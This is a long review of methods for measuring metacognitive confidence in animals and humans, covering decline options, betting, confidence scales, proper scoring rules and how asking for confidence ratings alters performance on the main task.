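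Experimenters can't tell an animal that the payoff for declining has changed. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals need many hundreds of training trials before they use a decline option strategically. If an experimenter then changes the payoff and waits for behaviour to settle, the animal may only have learned a new habit.

Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues (2014), in *Cashing out*, avoided the wait by making the risk change from trial to trial. Macaques and people classified stimuli of varying difficulty and built up rewards. They lost all of these rewards if they made an error, but could collect them at any point with a "cashout" response.

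If each right answer adds one reward and *n* rewards are already at stake, an error loses all *n*. Looking only one trial ahead, the agent should continue when *p*, its chance of a right answer, is greater than *n*/(*n* + 1). That threshold is one half with one reward at stake, three quarters with three and nine tenths with nine. The agent should therefore decline some stimuli late in a run that it should attempt early on.

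As their rewards accumulated, the monkeys cashed out over a wider range of stimuli, including easier ones. A fixed habit of avoiding certain stimuli can't produce this result, because the monkeys treated the same stimulus differently depending on what they stood to lose. A general dislike of hard trials is also an unlikely explanation. But a monkey could in principle learn a more complicated habit that depends on both the stimulus and the size of the stake, so varying the stake doesn't by itself prove that the monkey consulted its own uncertainty.

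### Koriat and Goldsmith's combined method

Even after changing what a subject loses by declining, the experimenter must still infer confidence from the decision to decline. In Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure, people rate their confidence in compulsory answers and also take the test with the option to skip, so confidence and declining are measured separately for every question. The experimenter can then measure memory (the share of compulsory answers that are right), monitoring sensitivity, the threshold, and control sensitivity (how closely the decision to answer or skip follows the ratings).

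To find the threshold, the experimenter tries each of the person's ratings as a cut-off and counts how many answers fit it. An answer fits if the person gave it and rated it at or above the cut-off, or withheld it and rated it below. The experimenter keeps the cut-off that fits the most answers.

Students' confidence predicted whether they chose to answer (control sensitivity) better than it predicted whether they were right (monitoring sensitivity). Among students who wrote their own answers, the rank correlation was 0.97 between confidence and choosing to answer, and 0.87 between confidence and being right. Among those given a list of options, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.68. Students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had nothing better to go on.

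The method can also hold memory constant while monitoring varies. In the experiment with deceptive questions, students knew fewer of the deceptive answers than the ordinary ones, which might have explained why skipping helped them so little. So Koriat and Goldsmith mixed 12 of the ordinary questions with 18 very hard ones to make a set that was just as difficult. Students got 11.2% of this set right when they had to answer, and 11.8% of the deceptive set. When they could skip, their accuracy rose to 63% on the matched set and only 21% on the deceptive one. (The 63% leaves out three of the 30 students, who skipped every question in the matched set and so had no accuracy to measure.)

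Because every compulsory answer has a confidence rating, the experimenter can calculate what a person would have scored at any threshold and draw the whole curve without running a separate test for each penalty. The second pass shows which point on the curve the person chose. One student could have reached perfect accuracy while giving nearly all the correct answers they knew, but was underconfident and withheld many of them under the harsh penalty.

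The drawback is that everyone takes the test twice, and the first pass can affect the second. Koriat and Goldsmith reversed the order for half the students in the deceptive experiment. Students who had already given compulsory answers and ratings used a higher threshold when they could skip (0.75, compared with 0.56 for those who started with the skipping pass), mostly because of the deceptive questions. An experimenter who wants to know how selective people normally are should therefore vary the order or start with the pass that allows skipping.

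To apply the method to animals, researchers need a measure of confidence that is separate from the decision to decline. Goldsmith and Koriat suggested hesitation. If a larger penalty made an animal decline more often but not hesitate more, that would be evidence that the penalty had changed the animal's threshold for answering but not its confidence.

Results from apes suggest that hesitation would be an awkward measure of uncertainty. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a study by Suda and Call in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans hesitated most on moderately difficult problems. They responded quickly to both very easy and very hard problems, though they usually got the very hard ones wrong. Hesitation may occur when two answers seem about equally likely to be right, in which case an animal that is confidently mistaken or has given up won't hesitate.

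### Penalties for wrong answers in exams

Some multiple-choice exams use the same payoffs. *No Special K!* (2007) describes experiments with questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, in which a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point in the milder condition. With *c* = 0.25 and no points for a blank, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, which is the chance of guessing right among five options. In general, a penalty of 1/(*k* − 1) on a question with *k* options makes the threshold equal to the guessing rate, 1/*k*.

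Deducting a quarter point for each wrong answer on a five-option question means blind guessing gains nothing on average, but it gives students no reason to leave a question blank. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right and should answer. A cautious student who skips 20 questions on which they would have been right 40% of the time loses an average of 20 × (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.25), or 5 points, and an examiner can't tell from the mark alone whether the loss reflects ignorance or caution.

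### Seven jays and a blue cup

In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) gave jays a simple decline option. A jay watched the experimenter put its favourite food under one of two red cups and then shuffle the cups, with one move in easy trials and three or four in hard ones. It could lift one red cup, or decline by lifting a blue cup that always held its second-favourite food. Nine jays started the experiment, but two lost interest. Each of the other seven was due to complete 88 trials, half of them easy.

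As a group, the jays were less accurate on hard trials and opted out of them more often. Three birds, Dolci, Jaylo and Poe, opted out of 71% to 75% of hard trials and were right on 80% to 83% of those they attempted. Loconsole and colleagues regard these three birds' results as strong evidence of uncertainty monitoring. They argue that a bird that had merely learned to avoid long shuffles would have performed at chance on those it attempted.

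That argument depends on how these birds would have done on all the hard trials, which the experiment didn't measure because it had no forced trials. If Dolci could follow a long shuffle 83% of the time, she would be expected to get 83% of her attempted trials right even if she chose them at random. The other four birds got between 34% and 64% of their attempted hard trials right, which suggests that the task was difficult for jays in general, but Dolci was also the most accurate bird on easy trials. The high accuracies are also based on very few answers. The reported percentages and p-values correspond to 10 right out of 12 for Dolci, 9 out of 11 for Jaylo and 12 out of 15 for Poe.

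The count of three successful birds depends partly on the statistical test. The researchers asked whether each bird opted out on more than half of the hard trials, but a bird without insight would not necessarily opt out half the time. Comparing each bird's hard trials with its own easy ones gives a different result. Chinook, one of the four birds counted as failures, opted out on 7% of easy trials and 43% of hard ones, a larger relative rise than Jaylo's, from 38% to 75%. Homer and Stuka also opted out at least twice as often when the shuffle was long. Only Godot's rate hardly changed, from 12% to 14%.

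How much a jay gives up by declining may explain much of the variation. If the favourite food is worth 1, an empty cup 0 and the second-favourite food *v*, a jay should opt out when its chance of picking the right red cup is below *v*. A bird that has completely lost track still has a 50% chance, so it should take the blue cup only if the second food is worth more than half as much to it as the first. The preference tests showed which food each bird liked better, but not by how much. Six of the seven chose their favourite more than 90% of the time, and some of them may have liked it so much that a guess was always worth the risk.

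Loconsole and colleagues suggest other reasons for the differences, including boldness, self-control and the food the birds got outside the experiment. Varying the amount of food under the blue cup would help separate these from monitoring. A jay that ignores one piece of cheese might take three, and if it did so mainly after long shuffles, its earlier refusals would be better explained by the small reward than by a lack of knowledge about its own memory.

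## Confidence ratings and the choice of scale

Confidence ratings avoid the missing answers that a decline option produces, because the agent still answers every question. But the agent also has to know how to use the scale, so a poor result may reflect trouble with the scale rather than poor monitoring of its own uncertainty.

### Before or after the answer

A rating given before the answer is a prediction based only on what the agent knows at that point. In *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues, 2025), 204 adults listened to two short sequences of tones and said whether they matched. After the first sequence, participants judged their memory or their chances of answering correctly, and they rated their confidence again after answering. Non-matching sequences were easy to tell apart in one half of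 the experiment and very similar in the other.

People were more accurate in the easy half, and more confident after answering. Their earlier judgements were no more optimistic than in the hard half, probably because the difficulty lay in the second sequence, which they hadn't yet heard.

A monkey's bet also depends on what it has seen by the time it bets. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes a task in which a monkey saw a drawing, picked it out from among four, and then bet on its answer. It bet less when the three wrong drawings resembled the right one. A monkey that had to bet before the four drawings appeared couldn't have taken this resemblance into account.

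An agent that rates its confidence after answering can also use its own behaviour as evidence, for example by treating a slow answer as doubtful. Nagamura and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's confidence tracked their performance more closely after they had responded. Experimenters should therefore ask for a rating before the answer to test whether an agent can judge the state of its memory, and after the answer to test whether it notices its errors. Asking at either point may change how well the agent does the main task.

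### How many levels

The quiz player from the four-cell table had strong confidence in 32 answers (30 right), middling confidence in 26 (18 right) and weak confidence in 42 (12 right). If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence 70% of the time and the same confidence 23.5% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives 0.82. This figure is called the AUROC. It is 0.5 for ratings that carry no information and 1 for ratings that separate right from wrong perfectly.

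On a two-level scale, the same player scores 0.78 if they count medium confidence as "confident" and 0.73 if they don't. The coarser scale loses information and makes the player's apparent monitoring sensitivity depend on where they set the cutoff.

A very fine scale has its own problems. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, asked 113 students which of two circles contained more dots, and measured their confidence on a 21-level scale, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Each student made 100 judgements, an average of fewer than five per level. Accuracy did not rise at every step up the scale with any of the three methods used to collect the ratings. An experimenter can merge neighbouring levels afterwards but can't split a level that turns out to be too broad, so it's safer to have a few too many levels than too few, at least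 with people.

Adding levels to the scale is riskier with animals. In *Confidence judgments by humans and rhesus monkeys*, Shields, Smith and colleagues (2005) gave people and two monkeys the sparse-dense task with a confidence scale that both species could use. Each subject classified a box of pixels and then, without feedback on that answer, chose between responses with different rewards if the answer was right and different timeouts if it was wrong. The experimenters told the people to use these responses to express their confidence, while the monkeys had to learn what the responses meant from their consequences.

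People and both monkeys used a two-level scale appropriately, and one monkey performed almost identically to the people. People also used a three-level scale appropriately, but neither monkey used it as people did.

This could mean that monkeys have only two degrees of confidence, but they may instead have failed to learn the middle response. A subject should choose that response only when its confidence is neither high nor low, and even then it often gains little by doing so. Suppose the low response earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the middle response earns 2 or loses 1, and the high response earns 3 or loses 4. The middle response is then best when the chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. Its advantage is greatest when that chance is two thirds, and even there it earns an average of only a third of a point more than either of the others.

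A three-level scale tests both whether an animal can monitor itself and whether it can learn an extra rule. If an animal passes with two levels but fails with three, the failure isn't good evidence about its monitoring. Shields and colleagues tested only two monkeys, so their result doesn't show that the species can't use three levels.

Measuring confidence by waiting time avoids the need to teach a scale. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* describes an experiment in which a monkey chose a picture and then had to keep pressing it to get a drink of water. The drink came only if the choice was right and the monkey kept pressing for the required time, which varied unpredictably from 5.25 to 11.25 seconds. A monkey that thinks it's probably wrong should give up sooner, so the time it waits is a graded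 measure of its confidence.

A drink normally ends the wait, which hides how much longer the monkey would have waited. On about a fifth of correct trials, the experimenters therefore withheld the drink until the monkey let go. Waiting presumably also depends on thirst and patience, so two monkeys may differ in average waiting time without differing in confidence.

### Words, numbers and bets

Ratings such as "fairly sure" rank answers by confidence, which is enough to measure monitoring sensitivity, but measuring calibration requires probabilities. Massoni and colleagues told one group of students that they could treat a 0–100 scale as percentages or just give low numbers for low confidence and high numbers for high confidence. A student who did the latter might not have meant a 70% chance of being right by a rating of 70, so comparing that rating with the student's accuracy would not measure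 calibration.

The ends of the scale need clear labels too. In *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, people judging the tilt of a pattern used a ten-point scale from "pure guessing" to "certain to be correct". *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* describes a nine-point scale from 0% to 100% for judging which of two squares contained more dots. With two options, a pure guess has a 50% chance of being right, and 0% means the person is sure they made a mistake. Someone who chose 0% to mean "I was guessing" would look badly underconfident.

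The marker's starting position also affects ratings. On Massoni and colleagues' scale, the marker started at 75%, and a large share of the students' plain ratings were exactly 75%. On the ten-point scale for tilt judgements, the marker started at a random position on each trial, so its starting position did not consistently favour any one rating.

Animals can't read the labels on a confidence scale, so researchers can have them bet instead. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) tried this with rhesus monkeys in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007. In the memory task, a monkey saw six pictures one after another and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, it touched one of two icons to place a bet. According to the Association for Psychological Science, in *Monkeys' Ability to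 Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants*, the high-risk icon won three tokens after a right answer and lost three after a wrong one, while the low-risk icon always won one. The monkey got food when it had collected enough tokens.

If the monkey has a probability *p* of being right, a high-risk bet earns 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) tokens on average, which is more than the one token from a low-risk bet when *p* is above two thirds. Guessing among nine pictures succeeds 11% of the time, so a monkey that has forgotten the pictures has a strong reason to bet low. The monkeys chose high risk more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

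The two monkeys had previously learned to bet on perceptual judgements, such as which line was longest. They then bet appropriately straight away in both a new perceptual task and the memory task. A monkey that had only learned to bet low on lines of similar length would have had no rule for remembered pictures, but it could still have carried over a rule about its own behaviour, such as betting low after a slow answer.

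The low-risk icon gives the same reward after right and wrong answers, so a monkey that already intends to bet low has no reason to answer carefully. Its accuracy on those trials might then be lower than its memory would allow, which would make the monkey seem better at judging its own memory than it is. An extra reward for right answers under the low bet would solve this problem.

Some bets don't require training an animal to use icons. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, nine chimpanzees chose between two cups, one of which hid a whole grape. The experimenter then replaced the cup the chimpanzee hadn't chosen with a visible half grape and let it choose again. On half of the 24 trials, the chimpanzee had seen which cup the grape went under, so it had no reason to swap. On the other half it had to guess, and a 50% chance of a whole grape is worth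 as much on average as a certain half. A chimpanzee that swaps more often after guessing is treating its guess as less than certain. The experimenters concluded that chimpanzees recognise that their guesses could be wrong.

A bet isn't necessarily a purer measure of confidence than a rating. Ferrigno and colleagues describe an experiment in which people expected to remember large-print words better than small-print ones, but didn't. Monkeys likewise bet more on high-contrast drawings than on faint ones, although they were equally accurate on both.

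### Loss aversion

People generally mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy winning it, and this affects their bets. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, measured the effect in 13 people, who each did 2,880 trials over two days. On each trial, they briefly saw a string of letters, said whether it was a word, and bet either 50p or a higher amount on being right. The higher amount was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block. They won the amount they bet if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. One randomly chosen trial from each block counted for real money.

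Someone who wants only to make as much money as possible should bet high whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong, regardless of the size of the high bet. But people bet high less often as the stakes rose, even when they were right and the letters were most visible. They told words from non-words equally well at every stake.

Fleming and Dolan fitted a model of how each person valued wins and losses. In the model, losses counted 2.74 times as much as wins on average. If that were the only distortion, a person would bet high only when their chance of being right was above 2.74/3.74, or about 73%, whatever the stake. But people became more cautious as the stakes rose. The model can explain this only if the pain of a loss also grows faster with its size than the pleasure of a win.

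Most of the change was in people's threshold for betting high. An experimenter who counted high bets after right answers would conclude that people were less aware of the letters in the £10 blocks than in the £1 blocks, although their perception hadn't changed.

When the letters were hardest to see, higher stakes also seemed to reduce monitoring sensitivity. Fleming and Dolan's measure of how well the bets separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.91 in the £1 blocks to 0.50 in the £10 blocks. Their model doesn't predict this drop, because in it a larger stake changes only the threshold. High stakes may have led people to use their confidence less well, or the measure may not have fully removed the effect of the threshold. Either way, the same person could seem to have about half as much insight when the high bet is £10 as when it is £1.

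### Rewarding honest ratings

If people's pay doesn't depend on their confidence ratings, they have no financial reason to think about the ratings carefully or report them honestly. Paying more for ratings closer to the truth (100% for a right answer, 0% for a wrong one) gives them a reason, but it encourages exaggeration if the payment falls in direct proportion to the gap. A person who is 70% sure would earn an average of 58 points out of 100 by saying 70%, but 70 points by saying 100%.

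Squaring the gap fixes this. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes an experiment that used the following rule, which is known as a quadratic or Brier reward:

points = 100 × [1 − (outcome − stated confidence)²]

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows what a person who is 70% sure can expect.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average points |
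|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 75 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 |

The same holds for any probability. If the person's answer has a probability *p* of being right and they state *r*, their average score is

100 × [1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*²] = 100 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]

The person's rating affects only (*r* − *p*)², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*, and leaves *p*(1 − *p*) unchanged.

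The incentive to avoid small misstatements is weak. A rating that is off by ten percentage points loses an average of one point. In the experiment above, 15,000 points earned £1, so that error cost less than a hundredth of a penny.

The rule can also reward bad answers, because on an open question a player could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and get the full 100 points. A bonus of 100 points for each right answer fixes this, because an answer that is more likely to be right then always scores higher on average. The bonus doesn't change which rating is best to state, since it is the same whatever rating the player gives.

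The score also doesn't measure monitoring sensitivity. With the stated confidences from the earlier quiz, the sound player would average 84 points per question, the flat player 76 and the overconfident player 69. The overconfident player separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the flat player does, but scores lower because the rule penalizes poor calibration heavily.

Massoni and colleagues tested a version of this reward against plain ratings. One group of students picked from a list of letters, each standing for one payment if they were right and another if they were wrong. The researchers had calculated the payments from the quadratic rule, but didn't tell the students that the letters corresponded to levels of confidence. Almost two thirds of this group's choices corresponded to exactly 50% or 100% confidence, about twice the share in the other groups.

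A dislike of risk could explain the surplus at 50%, since the table shows that stating 50% earns the same amount whatever happens. It can't explain the surplus at 100%, the riskiest choice. Perhaps many students didn't understand the list. Asking for a percentage and explaining how it affects the payment might work better.

A third group used a method called matching probability. After answering, each student held a ticket that paid ten cents if the answer was right. The student stated the lowest chance of winning at which they would swap the ticket for a lottery that also paid ten cents. The computer drew a chance at random. If it was above the stated figure, the student got a lottery with that chance of winning, and otherwise they kept the ticket.

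Here too, students do best by reporting their true confidence. A student who is 70% sure but says 50% may have to swap the ticket for a 60% lottery. If they say 90%, they may have to keep the ticket when they could have had an 80% lottery. Every outcome is ten cents or nothing, so even someone who hates losing wants the best chance of winning.

The researchers calculated how confident an ideal observer with each student's eyesight would have been. Ratings from matching probability came closest to this ideal overall. They also matched best on AUROC, where the students' actual and predicted values correlated at 0.36, compared with 0.29 for plain ratings and 0.06 for the list of letters. But with 35 to 40 students per group, the gap between 0.36 and 0.29 could easily be chance. The marker that started at 75% also put the plain ratings at a disadvantage, so the experiment gives only modest support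 for using the more complicated method.

Birds have used a simple version of matching probability. *Information Seeking in Animals* (Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2011 experiment by Nakamura and colleagues with six pigeons and three bantams. After picking one of four images in a memory test, a bird chose between a risky icon, which brought a reward only if its answer was right, and a safe icon, which brought one 33% of the time regardless. Neither choice could lose the bird any food. If the rewards are the same size, the bird should choose the risky icon when its chance of being right is above one third, and the safe icon when it is guessing, because a guess is right only a quarter of the time.

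Eight of the nine birds chose the safe icon more often after wrong answers than after right ones, and some also did so with new images. Pigeons did worse when they had to decide before the test whether to take it, and the timing or the payoffs may explain the difference. Betting after the answer isn't enough by itself, though. In one experiment, Sutton and Shettleworth's pigeons also judged their answers afterwards, and they showed no consistent sign of monitoring their memory.

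### Rating a memory or betting on it

Studies that compare species often compare people's ratings with animals' bets. Nagamura and colleagues' experiment with tones tested whether the two are interchangeable in people. Each participant did 72 trials. After the first sequence, 100 participants said whether they remembered it, while the other 104 placed a high-risk or low-risk bet on the answer they were about to give. The two groups were equally accurate and, on average, gave the confident response equally often.

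The researchers compared the groups' M-ratios, which divide a person's monitoring sensitivity by that of an ideal observer with the same skill at the main task. A value of 1 means that the person makes full use of the available information. The M-ratio was higher in the group that bet, but below 1 in both groups. The size of the advantage is very uncertain. The researchers estimated it as a coefficient of 8.8, probably on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 17.7.

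The two groups were judging slightly different things. A person may remember the first sequence well and still answer wrongly because the second is so similar. Saying "I remember it" would then be true but would count as poor monitoring in the M-ratio. A bet is directly about whether the answer will be right. The feedback also differed, since one group learned whether each answer was correct and the other saw the points it had won or lost.

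The payoffs also gave participants who wanted to maximise their points no reason to bet low. A high-risk bet won two points or lost one, and a low-risk bet won one point or nothing. The high-risk bet is better on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. For someone who is purely guessing, that chance is exactly 50%, and both bets are worth half a point on average. The experimenters asked participants not to stick to one option, and the points were worth no money, so the low bets may reflect that request or a dislike of losing as much as a calculation about points.

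After answering, both groups rated their confidence on the same five-point scale, and the M-ratio was again higher in the group that had bet. A difference in response format can't directly explain this second result. Thinking about gains and losses, or seeing a score after each trial, may have made people attend more closely to their chances. The experiment shows that the instructions can change how well people seem to monitor their memory, but it doesn't show that bets measure confidence more accurately than ratings do. If monkeys that bet and people who rate get different scores, the difference may come from the instructions rather than the species.

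### Choosing the surer of two answers

Confidence forced choice uses no rating scale. The agent answers two questions and then says which answer is more likely to be right. A cautious person and a bold one may mean different things by "confident", but this doesn't affect which answer they are surer of.

The overconfident quiz player would make the same choices as the sound player because both rank their answers in the same order. Given one right answer and one wrong one, and guessing when equally confident in both, each would pick the right one as the surer answer 82% of the time. This is the AUROC for the three-level scale. The flat player would pick the right one half the time.

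The method gives no information about calibration, because someone who thinks all their answers are probably wrong may make the same choices as someone who thinks they are all probably right. Each monitoring judgement also requires two answers, and a pair of answers that are both right or both wrong doesn't show directly whether the agent can tell right answers from wrong ones. The quiz player gets 60% of answers right, so only 48% of random pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer.

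In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, Caziot and Mamassian (2021) used the method with 16 people. On each trial, a person judged whether a striped pattern was tilted left or right and whether a patch was red or green, then said which judgement they were surer of. The two tasks were so different that the person couldn't choose simply by comparing the strength of the tilt and the colour. The first experiment had 882 of these pairs and took 75 to 90 minutes.

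Caziot and Mamassian deliberately biased people's perception. In their first experiment, they briefly showed a strongly tilted pattern or a strongly coloured patch before the one people had to judge, which changed how the second one looked. People's confidence followed what they perceived, even when it was wrong. Caziot and Mamassian argue that confidence reflects how likely a person is to give the same answer again, rather than how likely that answer is to be true. For example, someone who confidently but wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia would probably name it again tomorrow. An experimenter who scores answers only for correctness may therefore underestimate how well people judge the reliability of their own perception.

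In an earlier version of the method, people chose which question to answer. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009), in *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, showed people two striped patterns buried in visual noise and asked them to pick the one they felt surer about, then say which way it was tilted. To test whether choosing helped, they made the second pattern a flipped copy of the first on some trials. The copy looked different but was equally hard to judge, so choosing couldn't improve accuracy. People were more accurate when the second pattern was not a copy, though they didn't know there were two kinds of trial.

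This comparison serves the same purpose as forced trials, but the person always has a choice, so a missing option can't surprise or frustrate them. It also needs no confidence scale, which makes it promising for animals that struggle with a third confidence level.

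## How asking about confidence changes the main task

Every method of collecting confidence ratings assumes that asking people how sure they are doesn't change their answers. Psychologists use the term reactivity for a change in main-task performance caused by asking for a monitoring judgement. If ratings are reactive, the experimenter is measuring an agent that behaves differently from one that isn't asked for them.

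A confidence rating given at the same time as an answer could easily interfere with it. A rating given afterwards could too, though it is less obvious how. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, point out that by the fifth trial a person has rated four answers and expects to rate the next one. While working on the fifth answer, the person may check it more carefully or start collecting reasons for doubt. An unexpected rating would avoid this problem, but an experimenter can collect only one from each person.

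### Rating and answering at once

Some experiments save time by combining the answer and the rating in one response. Double and Birney tested this format with 40 psychology students, who saw two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and said which had more. One square always had 45 dots and the other 55. In half the blocks, they chose between two buttons, "left" and "right". In the other half, they chose among "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", and the experimenters counted either left button as "left".

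Accuracy fell from 78% with two buttons to 75% with four, and the average response time rose from 1,167 to 1,550 milliseconds. The slower responses mean little, since choosing among four buttons takes longer than choosing between two. But the students had no time limit, so time pressure didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

A second experiment, with 40 students, added blocks in which they first answered "left" or "right" and then rated the answer "definitely" or "maybe" correct.

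| Type of block | Accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 79.2% | 1,413 ms |
| Rating after the answer | 79.8% | 1,412 ms |
| Rating with the answer | 71.3% | 1,696 ms |

Answering and rating at the same time lowered accuracy by about 8 points this time, compared with 3 before, although the dots and buttons were the same. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Rating after answering made no detectable difference. However, each student did all three types of block, so habits picked up while rating may have carried over to the blocks without ratings, which would hide an effect.

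Double and Birney ran a third experiment, with 80 students, to test whether four buttons are harder to use than two. Half the students had to wait 4.5 seconds after the dots disappeared before they saw any buttons. This gave them time to decide, but they then faced the same two or four buttons as everyone else. Ratings lowered accuracy only in the group that didn't wait.

The number of buttons therefore didn't cause the students who waited to press the wrong one. Knowing during the wait that they would have to express their confidence didn't measurably hurt their accuracy either. But four buttons might still distract someone who hasn't yet decided, whatever their labels. A version with four buttons unrelated to confidence would test this.

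Double and Birney suspect that people judge their confidence partly from information that doesn't help with the dots, such as how good they think they are at the task and how well they have done so far. Thinking about this while deciding could draw attention away from the dots. Double and Birney didn't test this explanation directly, and they acknowledge that people may instead give more weight to unhelpful features of the dots.

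An effect of this size could seriously distort a comparison between forced and choice trials. If an experimenter collected combined ratings only on forced trials, accuracy would fall on those trials, and the agent would seem to have better insight than it does. Frustration at a missing decline option can distort the comparison in the same way.

### Slower, more careful answers

Other experiments have found that rating confidence after answering slows people down without making them less accurate. In 2003, the psychologists Petrusic and Baranski asked people to compare the sizes of two squares, which stayed on the screen until they answered. People took longer when they had to rate their confidence, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that people in the 2003 experiment made more errors on 80% of the stimuli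 when they gave ratings, and that with only 28 participants the experiment may have missed a real effect.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* that rating their confidence made people slower and more accurate. In one experiment, 28 students judged whether a rectangle contained more orange or more blue. In another, 28 students judged which of two circles contained more dots. After each answer, they either rated their confidence from 1 to 4 or pressed the number in that range that the computer had highlighted. Both conditions required a second key press, so any difference between them was more likely to come from judging confidence.

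With confidence ratings, accuracy rose from 79% to 82% for the colours and from 85% to 87% for the dots. Median response times also rose, from 1.52 to 1.74 seconds for the colours and from 0.94 to 1.06 seconds for the dots.

Li and colleagues analysed these results with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence. Each moment of looking at the rectangle moves the tally a little towards "orange" or "blue", and the person answers when one colour is far enough ahead. The response threshold is the size of the lead they require. (It's separate from the level of confidence below which an agent declines.)

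A simplified example shows how raising the response threshold makes answers more accurate but slower. Suppose each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of favouring the right colour. A person who answers as soon as one colour is three pieces ahead will be right 77% of the time and need about 8 pieces on average. A person who waits for a lead of four will be right 84% of the time but need about 13. The second person is more accurate only because they are more cautious about committing to an answer, not because they see better or think faster.

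Li and colleagues found that asking for confidence ratings raised the response threshold in both experiments, which suggests that the question reminded people that they might be wrong. They detected no change in how fast people gathered evidence or in how long they took over other steps, such as pressing the key. If ratings worked as a distracting second task, people should have been slower in at least one of these.

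More caution improves accuracy only if the extra time brings more evidence. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the picture stayed on the screen until the student answered, whereas Double and Birney's dots vanished after 160 milliseconds. This may partly explain why the results differ, but it can't fully explain it, because accuracy didn't improve with Petrusic and Baranski's squares, which also stayed on the screen. Li and colleagues suggest that people in earlier experiments may have tired during longer sessions.

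### Effects that outlast the ratings

Bonder and Gopher (2019), in *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task*, tested whether rating confidence affects later trials without ratings. In their task, 44 students saw a small square for 80 milliseconds and said whether the gap in its outline was on the left or the right. One group rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each of 200 practice trials. A second group had a 1.5-second pause instead, the average time the first group took to give a rating. A third group practised with neither. All three groups then did 400 trials without ratings or added pauses.

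On these later trials, the students who had practised with ratings were more accurate than those who had practised with neither (*p* = 0.036). They were no slower when they were right, but took longer when they were wrong. Bonder and Gopher think that rating their answers taught these students to monitor each trial and spend more time on the difficult ones.

The comparison with the pause group is more informative, because a pause gives people time to rest and get ready for the next trial even if they don't judge their confidence. The advantage over this group fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), so the pause may explain some of the benefit. The groups had only 14 or 15 students each. The results of the group that practised with neither had appeared in an earlier paper, so its members may not have been assigned at random.

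If the effect is real, an experimenter can't measure normal performance by turning off the ratings halfway through a session. It would also mean that ratings can create some of the monitoring they are supposed to measure.

### One word in the question

An average effect of zero can result from opposite effects on different people. Double and Birney (2019) gave online participants 12 puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. After each puzzle, one group rated their confidence in their answer. The other two groups rated a pair of coloured squares unrelated to the puzzles. One rated their confidence that the squares matched, and the other rated how closely the squares matched.

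The groups' average scores were almost the same, at 7.06, 7.18 and 6.88 out of 12. But participants had predicted their scores beforehand, and those with high expectations tended to do better in the two groups whose question contained the word "confident", even when the question was about squares. This suggests that the word reminded people of how good they believed they were, and that this could affect them without their reflecting on their answers.

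A second experiment replaced "How confident are you" with "How likely is it" for one group. People who expected to do badly scored lower with the original wording than similar people who only compared squares, but there was no significant difference with the new wording. Double and Birney recommend rewording the question as a remedy, but the evidence for this is modest because the effects of the two wordings didn't differ significantly.

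The new wording also changed the ratings. The rank correlation between ratings and correctness was 0.68 for "confident" and 0.44 for "likely". An experimenter who used different wording for two groups could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in monitoring sensitivity.

### The effort of declining

A decline option might also interfere with the main task, since the agent has to decide whether to answer as well as what to answer. Experimenters have tested for the reverse effect by giving the agent something else to think about and checking whether it still declines.

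Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2013), in *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques*, tested four monkeys in the sparse-dense task. Besides "sparse" and "dense", the monkeys had a third response, which either declined the trial or classified the box as "middle", the right answer for boxes of intermediate density. On some trials, the monkeys also had to hold something in memory while they judged the box. This memory load disrupted declining far more than it disrupted "sparse", "middle" or "dense" responses.

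Monkeys use the "middle" response for the same sort of box that they tend to decline, which makes it a useful comparison. If the load had only made it harder to see which boxes were intermediate, it should have disrupted both responses about equally. Smith and colleagues conclude that declining depends especially on working memory and attention. Subias and colleagues report a similar pattern for monkeys' confidence judgements, which a competing load impaired without affecting accuracy on the main task.

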